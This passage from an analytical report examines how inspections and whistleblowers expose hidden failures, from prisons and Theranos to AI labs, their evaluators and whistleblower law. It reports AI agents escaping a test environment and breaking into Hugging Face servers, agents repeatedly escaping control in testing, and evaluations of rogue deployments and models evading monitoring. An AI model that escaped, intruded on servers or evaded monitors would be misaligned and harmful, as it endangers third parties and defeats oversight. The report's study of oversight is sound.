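On 16 August the chief inspector, Peter Clarke, issued an Urgent Notification, which obliges the justice secretary to respond publicly within 28 days. The inspectorate had done this only twice before. The Ministry of Justice took over Birmingham prison on 20 August, eleven days after the inspection ended (Ministry of Justice, 2018). It planned to replace the governor and move out 300 prisoners (Bates, 2018, *MoJ takes control of Birmingham prison from G4S amid safety concerns*).

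Much of this was already known. INQUEST (2018), a charity that works on deaths in custody, pointed out that inspection and monitoring bodies had repeatedly alerted the ministry to systemic failings. Officials had also been working with G4S for some time to raise standards. The inspection was valuable because it gave the ministry a detailed, current account that it could not ignore, but that is different from discovering something only a few insiders know.

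The case also shows how quickly a visit's findings can go out of date. In early 2017, soon after serious disturbances, inspectors saw a prison that was shaken but determined to improve. Eighteen months later, inspectors gave it their lowest mark in all four areas they assess, making it only the second prison to receive that result. The earlier inspectors may have misjudged the prison, or it may have collapsed in between. Clarke believed it had collapsed and called for an independent inquiry into how that happened.

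### How the misses and finds differed

Whether visits were announced helps explain some of these results, but not all. An unannounced visit would have made it much harder to stage Theresienstadt, and perhaps to put up extinguishers in Karachi. It would have made no difference on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew hid nothing. Keogh's first visits were announced, and reviewers mostly said that the later, unannounced ones helped them confirm or retest what they had already found. The unannounced visits were most useful for catching temporary changes, such as extra nurses.

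The two groups of cases differ more clearly in whether people could talk to the visitors privately. Rossel had no private conversations with ordinary inhabitants, and the patients at Whorlton Hall had little chance to speak safely. Keogh's reviewers could talk to nurses without their managers, and prisoners in Birmingham could tell inspectors that they were afraid. However, the nurses and prisoners were easier to hear from. A nurse can ask to speak in confidence and a prisoner can fill in a questionnaire, but a patient who barely speaks may need weeks with someone familiar before he can convey what happened to him.

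Prior information was also available in several of the cases where visitors missed serious failures. The ICRC knew how the Nazis were treating Jews elsewhere, and the CQC had patients' allegations from 2015. In Keogh's review, such information became a list of questions that a team had to pursue on the wards. That probably helped, but warning signs also lead visitors to places where there is more to find. Both visits that found serious failures were to institutions with known troubles, so the six cases can't show how much of the success came from better preparation and how much from there being more to find.

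The power to return was least effective on its own. Rossel had no right to return, but the CQC did, and it visited Whorlton Hall repeatedly. Each time, the same group of staff could mislead inspectors, and the patients still had no one they trusted. Keogh's teams returned unannounced and compared the wards with what they had seen on the first visit. An inspector could have done something similar at Whorlton Hall by arriving on a Saturday night with the restraint log and the names of everyone who had recently left.

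## What whistleblowers and other insiders disclose

Former staff of Whorlton Hall could have told inspectors about the "alpha group" years before Murphy interviewed them. Some insiders volunteer such information before any visitor asks. An insider disclosure is information about a problem that a current or former employee gives to an outsider, with or without the employer's consent. It can reveal a problem that no visitor has seen, or help the next visitor decide where to look.

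### Who exposes fraud

The best figures on disclosures come from fraud, because researchers can trace fraud cases through lawsuits and press reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the process that brought each fraud to light.

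| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors are the closest equivalent here to site visitors, since they come in every year, interview staff and read the books. Auditors and the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, together exposed as many frauds as employees did. The employees' share may be too low, because an employee might have secretly tipped off a journalist who seemed to have found a fraud alone. The researchers also credited each case to whoever exposed it first, so they attributed Enron to a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

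Tips matter even more in ordinary workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly 24% of all cases. In the association's 2024 report, external audits uncovered only 3%.

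In most of the association's cases, someone was stealing from the employer, with a median loss of $104,000. Managers want to know about such thefts. In the corporate frauds, an employee who spoke up was usually accusing the boss. A safety problem that management tolerates is more like the corporate frauds.

### What the fraud figures leave out

Both samples contain only detected frauds, so the 17% is employees' share of those frauds, not the chance that an employee will expose a given fraud. In a later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. They compared companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed with companies that didn't, reasoning that a new auditor looks harder for fraud. If that estimate applied to the earlier sample, employees would have exposed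 about 6% of all frauds and auditors about 3%.

The shares also don't measure how well each method works per attempt. A large company has thousands of employees who are there every day, and one team of auditors who mainly check whether the accounts are fair. Auditors became more active when their duties changed, and their share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after new standards and the scandals of 2001 and 2002. A visitor with an explicit duty to look for a problem may do much better than these averages.

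It is harder to say how closely fraud resembles poor safety. Someone who finds two sets of accounts knows this is wrong, but an engineer who thinks a test was too short may not be sure, and may never find out whether it was.

### Why most insiders say nothing

Financial rewards seem to affect whether employees report what they know. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the US government, and under the False Claims Act a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Unless healthcare workers are far better at noticing fraud, many employees in other industries presumably knew something and did not report it.

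The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence is often a property of a whole organization. Managers who dislike bad news, or who believe that staff are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy, make decisions centrally and don't ask for feedback. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. In a 2003 follow-up with Patricia Hewlin, Morrison and Milliken interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of getting a reputation as a troublemaker.

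Employees may stay silent even when they have a decent boss. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson described unwritten rules that people bring to work, such as not criticizing something the boss may have helped create, not speaking without solid data, and not raising a problem in front of the boss's own superior. People often hold these beliefs without having tested them on their present manager. In the studies, the beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after the researchers controlled for other known influences. A company can therefore have a sincere open-door policy that few employees use.

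Some of these rules apply less when employees talk to an outsider. An engineer who won't raise a problem in a meeting because it would embarrass the boss might tell a visitor about it in private, which is one advantage of a visit over an internal hotline. The rule about solid data probably still applies, so employees would keep quiet about the early, uncertain worries that are most useful to a visitor.

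Silence also affects how to interpret the number of complaints a company receives. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million employee reports made through internal systems at US public companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

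This finding supports what Carrie Tolstedt told the examiners at Wells Fargo, that a high number of complaints can be a sign of health. But it is an average across companies, so it did not justify leaving the 700 complaints unexamined. The companies with more reports may also have been better run in other ways, so the reports themselves may not have prevented any lawsuits. A company with hardly any internal reports deserves more suspicion from a visitor than one with many, and the visitor's next step is to find out what happened to the reports.

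An outsider learns even less from the absence of public whistleblowers. Suppose a serious hidden problem leads to a public disclosure one time in ten, and a company without such a problem faces a serious but mistaken accusation one time in a hundred. An outsider who starts with a 30% estimate that a company has such a problem should lower it only to 28% if nobody has come forward. A disclosure would raise the estimate to 81%, but only if false accusations are that rare.

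### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, writes that the pharmacy chain Walgreens sent a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to examine Theranos in 2010 before a partnership. Hunter asked to see the laboratory, but Theranos didn't show it to him.

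By late 2013 Theranos was testing patients' blood on ordinary analysers from other manufacturers in an upstairs laboratory, and on its own Edison devices in a downstairs room that staff called Normandy. When a state inspector came that December, Holmes's deputy, Sunny Balwani, told staff not to enter or leave Normandy during the visit. The inspector spent several hours upstairs and found fairly minor problems.

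Before Vice President Joe Biden toured a Theranos site in July 2015, staff cleared and repainted a room and filled it with rows of a newer device that the company didn't use for patients. Biden called what he saw the laboratory of the future.

Erika Cheung worked in the laboratory for about six months, until April 2014. In September 2015 she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. She reported that the Edisons had serious problems with accuracy and stability, and that the company had told staff to keep testing patients despite them. Laboratories check the quality of their devices by testing samples whose true values they already know. Cheung wrote that when the Edisons failed these checks, staff discarded inconvenient results as outliers.

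Federal inspectors arrived within days, returned in November to finish, and eventually listed 45 deficiencies. The laboratory's own records showed that 29% of the Edisons' quality checks in October 2014 were outside the acceptable range, as were 87% of the checks for one hormone test in February 2015. These failures happened after Cheung left, so the problem she described had continued.

In January 2016, CMS told Theranos that its laboratory put patients' health in immediate jeopardy. The most serious finding concerned a blood-clotting test used to set doses of the drug warfarin. Cheung had written about quality checks, so the inspectors also found a problem outside the specific complaint they came with. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate.

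The same laboratory went from minor problems at one inspection to immediate jeopardy at the next. In her letter, Cheung told inspectors which devices to ask about and which records would show whether she was right. Greater composure from the people upstairs would not have helped Theranos once the inspectors asked for the Edisons' quality records.

Other things had also changed. Such laboratories are due for inspection every two years, so an inspection was coming anyway. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015, between the inspectors' two visits. The inspectors also had nearly two more years of records to read than the state inspector had. The case shows how a disclosure can direct a visit, but one case can't show how much of the difference was due to the letter.

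Only a few of the several hundred people who worked at Theranos talked to regulators or reporters. Cheung did so about 17 months after she left, and after the company's lawyers had sent her a threatening letter.

### How disclosures mislead

Cheung was right, but many people who report problems are wrong or can't show that they're right. NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for thousands of organizations, found that its median client substantiated about 45% of the reports it resolved in 2023. The organizations were judging complaints about themselves, so the true share of accurate reports could be higher. Some of the reports they upheld may also have been wrong.

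An honest employee can be mistaken because they see only part of the organization. A technician who sees one safety test cancelled may not know that another department ran a better one. Carmen Segarra's recordings from the New York Fed let listeners judge the conversations for themselves, but the 46 hours of audio covered only the meetings she attended.

An insider's grievance is a poor guide to the accuracy of their account. An employee who was passed over for promotion has a reason to exaggerate, but one who was punished for reporting a real fault will be just as angry. Outsiders can't easily distinguish the two by tone, but they can check whether the person described the problem before the dispute began and whether the account contains details that someone else could confirm.

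The people who speak out are also not a random sample of those who know. Suppose 300 people leave a large company in a year, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of publicly denouncing its culture, however good or bad it is. There is then a 78% chance that at least one will. A single denunciation is therefore weak evidence about a company of that size. Twenty would be much stronger evidence, unless the same viral post had prompted them all.

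Retaliation distorts the sample further. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, 45% of the employees who came forward did so anonymously. Of those who were named, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. These are the employees' own allegations, but whether or not they are true, they may deter colleagues from coming forward. Anonymity protects employees but makes it harder for a regulator to ask them what they meant.

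### OpenAI's exit agreements

Public disclosures by insiders at AI companies began to attract wide attention in May 2024, when several safety researchers left OpenAI. One of them, Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the control of future AI systems, wrote on leaving that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

It then emerged that OpenAI had been asking people who left to promise never to disparage it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

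In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the thirteen were not illegal.

Because of these agreements, outsiders should take little reassurance from how few former employees criticized OpenAI before May 2024. People who had signed would have said nothing whether or not they had concerns. An evaluator who wants to interview former staff should therefore first ask what they have signed and whether the company will release them from it in writing.

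### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

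An interview with Coxon in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) is more useful for judging his evidence. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and left two months before he would have received his first shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

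The headline of the *Fortune* story refers to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but according to the article, the three years covered both companies. A reader who saw only the headline would think he had worked at Anthropic nine times as long as he had.

Coxon gave up shares, which suggests that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right. His most reassuring statement, that he had not seen corners cut, is also credible because it didn't help his case. But four months is a short time to notice cut corners, especially for someone whose job wasn't to look for them.

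Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems act as people intend. His reply was in some ways more informative than Coxon's warning, because he was senior, still employed there and well placed to know about a plan. His willingness to say so publicly also suggests that some staff can speak against the company's interests, though a junior employee might not feel as free to.

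Within a month, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he said AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

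Robinson also argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and improving its safeguards when something goes wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thought that this guarantees occasional failures, and that they grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

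That reply doesn't contradict Robinson, because a company that works by trial and error does keep strengthening its practices. The disagreement is about whether learning this way is too risky. Someone who wrote 12 safety reports would have known a lot about what happens just before a launch and perhaps less about research that never became a product.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

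OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but disclosed no specific reasons. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

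The three gave their account in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their explanations differ from person to person:

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still making up the rules for such an investigation |
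| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and senior people supported the work |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

They also denied leaking information to a news site about a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own work, including an effort to get companies to agree to limits on such techniques.

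NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes the company's response to some of this. OpenAI said that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This wording suggests that some of it concerned that work. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping the promise to give outside evaluators access. The memo also said that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

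An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule that nobody had enforced before, and OpenAI may have chosen to enforce it because it disliked how close they were to METR. Documents could settle much of this, such as the written policy on the relevant dates, the messages to METR and a record of how the company treated others who did the same. OpenAI holds nearly all of them. It may have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but until it gives details, its claim of clear violations and the researchers' denial both remain untested.

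The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers, who have the most reason to believe it, say in their letter that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. If that is true, any evaluator can learn less. In the earlier example of 15 interviews in the right department, the chance of hearing about the problem would fall from 79% to 37% if one in ten of those who knew would talk, instead of one in three. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an outside evaluator, as the three researchers asked.

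In the same months, METR and another outside group reported on the Hugging Face attack, using records that OpenAI let them examine. The public therefore had two very different kinds of evidence about the company.

### Facts, risks and culture

Most of these public statements mix observations with opinions, and a reader has to separate them before deciding what they show.

| Statement | Type of claim | How an outsider could check it |
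|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI models know when someone is testing them | Fact | Run tests and read the models' written reasoning |
| Coxon: he saw no compromise of safety at Anthropic | Fact, within four months | Ask people who worked there longer |
| Korbak: OpenAI told him he was dismissed over METR | Fact | Ask the others in the meeting and read the personnel file |
| Coxon: the companies are gambling with our lives | Judgement of risk | Examine the arguments and compare expert opinion |
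| Robinson: trial and error guarantees failures | Judgement of risk | Compare incidents over time with how capable the systems were |
| Robinson: OpenAI's culture is broken | Judgement of culture | Look for decisions in which safety lost to a deadline |

Insiders have the biggest advantage over outsiders on facts. Cheung knew about the discarded results because she worked beside the machines. Coxon had read much of the same research as experts elsewhere on the risk that AI will kill people, and his four months at Anthropic added little to it. His factual claim that colleagues privately believe in the danger is easier to support, because some of them agreed with him in public.

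Judgements of culture fall in between. Robinson took part in 12 launches, so his opinion presumably rests on many decisions he watched. But a reader who knows only his opinion can't tell whether he saw managers overrule a safety objection or merely disliked the pace. If a visiting team could ask him only one question, it should ask which launch worried him most and which documents record it.

Public bodies can also mix the different kinds of claim. California, for example, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control of AI. The employees' judgement is about the technology, and would be just as true or false if OpenAI's culture were excellent. The complaint's allegation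 that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks bears much more directly on culture, as does its statement that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations yet.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to protect whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

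According to Sayidali and colleagues, SB 53 covers reports of a danger only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) points out that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

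SB 53 doesn't list posts on X, essays in *The Atlantic* or conversations with METR as protected disclosures, so it would have given little protection for most of what insiders said in the autumn of 2026. It also doesn't clearly protect an employee who thinks a company's safety culture is deteriorating but can't connect this to a catastrophe or a breach of the law, even though these early warnings are what a visitor would most like to hear.

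A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. It covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. They can report inside the company or to an authority. They can also go public if nobody acts on the report in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. That rule would matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company holds the documents, but a European law may do little for an employee in San Francisco.

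The directive still requires a suspected breach of the law, and a bad culture is not in itself a breach. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing culture. Its provisions for developers of the most advanced models include promoting a "healthy risk culture" and not retaliating against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026, senators proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far, though they see gaps in it. They mention a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within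 weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and such cases are hard to prove under any law.

Legal protection may also change behaviour less than legislators hope. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave employees of public companies new protection against retaliation in 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more frauds afterwards. They did find a large difference between healthcare, where whistleblowers could expect a share of the money recovered, and other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers a reward.

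## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In August 2019, the journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's San Francisco office to write a profile for *MIT Technology Review*. She also conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts. Her article, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020), described a company that behaved differently in private from how it presented itself in public.

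Many current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to talk or feared retaliation. They said that competition and the need for money were eroding OpenAI's founding ideals of openness and collaboration, and that the company was preoccupied with secrecy and staff loyalty. Sources also told her about a large, unannounced research project. In the office, executives explained the company's mission to her, which Schein would call an espoused value. Few people would have admitted to fearing retaliation in an interview their employer had arranged.

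Hao's profile of OpenAI mixes what she saw with what people told her, so readers can't tell exactly how much the three days contributed. Anonymous accounts are also hard to check, though the exit agreements that came to light in 2024 fit what her sources said about loyalty. Hao later said that OpenAI refused to talk to her for three years after the profile. Unlike a journalist, an evaluator who needs to come back every few months couldn't keep working after a refusal like that.

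### From testing models to examining companies

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models rather than the companies that built them. A company gave them a model shortly before releasing it, and they tried to find out what it could do. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks testing at that stage is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

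METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of four companies rather than of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it withstand strong countermeasures.

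The companies had no right to approve the report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. If six of 12 companies in such an exercise had a serious problem and three of those six left silently, readers would see nine companies, of which a third had the problem rather than half. METR names four participants, and readers can't tell from the list whether a fifth had started.

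METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main question. Any careful author might do the same, but METR gives this as an example of how its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It would presumably have been less likely to cut a weakly supported compliment. A detail that hardly matters to the risk of rogue agents may also matter a great deal to someone interested in culture. For instance, if a manager had brushed off METR's questions about a monitoring failure, METR might have reported the failure but left out the manager's reaction.

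METR has publicly criticized a company despite having good relations with it. In May 2026, it published a review finding that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. It had worked from documents, and a careful reader could have found the same faults without a visit.

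### Two short visits

According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found weaknesses that the company had not known about.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They already knew that something had gone wrong and could ask for the records of it, much like the federal inspectors who arrived at Theranos after Erika Cheung's letter. Their work therefore doesn't show whether a team could find an unreported problem in such a short visit.

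### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026, after Amodei's pledge of desks and badges at Anthropic. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without giving them employee-like access.

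Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in several categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. October's press coverage of Anthropic's remaining control over publication is based on this announcement, not on a complaint by METR.

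Fixed categories offer some protection, because embarrassment alone doesn't make a finding a trade secret. The protection is weaker when the company interprets the categories, since a damaging fact about safety may also reveal a detail about training methods. METR would then have to persuade Anthropic that it could publish the fact without the detail.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. The access is similar, but the examiners at Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo did not press the problems they saw. They also had legal authority to question the banks, whereas METR has only an agreement.

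Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's announcement says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had begun a longer assessment of Anthropic before these terms existed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models, mostly for analysing data. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each generation of AI helps to build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone to check the risks.

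METR's team put in about 140 working days, compared with 90 for ten reviewers on a nine-day nuclear plant review. It held about 15 interviews, which would have taken about two of those days if each lasted an hour. METR spent much of the assessment on records, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and surveys of staff. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

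Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

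Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary omits that the finding covers only well-specified tasks, which matters because nobody knows how far the gains extend to messier work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) mentions this limit but still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

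The interviews helped explain the numbers but did not produce them. Brinsa recounts that one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal polls on the company's internal messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence. A visitor who had only talked to staff might have accepted the figure of 12, or might have attributed the speedup mainly to hiring if they had met only the second researcher.

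Access to records also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, but less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

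The public sentence was not false, and Anthropic gave METR the document that showed how close the judgment was. A company that wanted to hide the difference could have refused. Still, someone who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the private version justified. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

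### What the redactions removed

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, not just the categories it announced in October. METR kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

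Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. This reason is plausible, because a report on how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain information its competitors could use. But readers have to take it on trust, because only METR and Anthropic know what is missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

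The redactions matter more because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Ofsted's test, two inspectors heard the same headteacher and disagreed about the school, but a second group of experts couldn't challenge METR's interpretation because they never saw the evidence. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress ask to see the full version. This would let someone else check METR's interpretation, although the evidence would still not be public.

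The amount of redaction is a poor measure of how open a company has been, because a report without redactions may come from evaluators who saw very little. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had made no redactions to their review, even though it could have vetoed all of it. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. The team that spent 11 weeks inside had seen much more that the company wanted to keep secret.

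### OpenAI's pilot with four organizations

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, which have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
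| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and correct their training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | At first, only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

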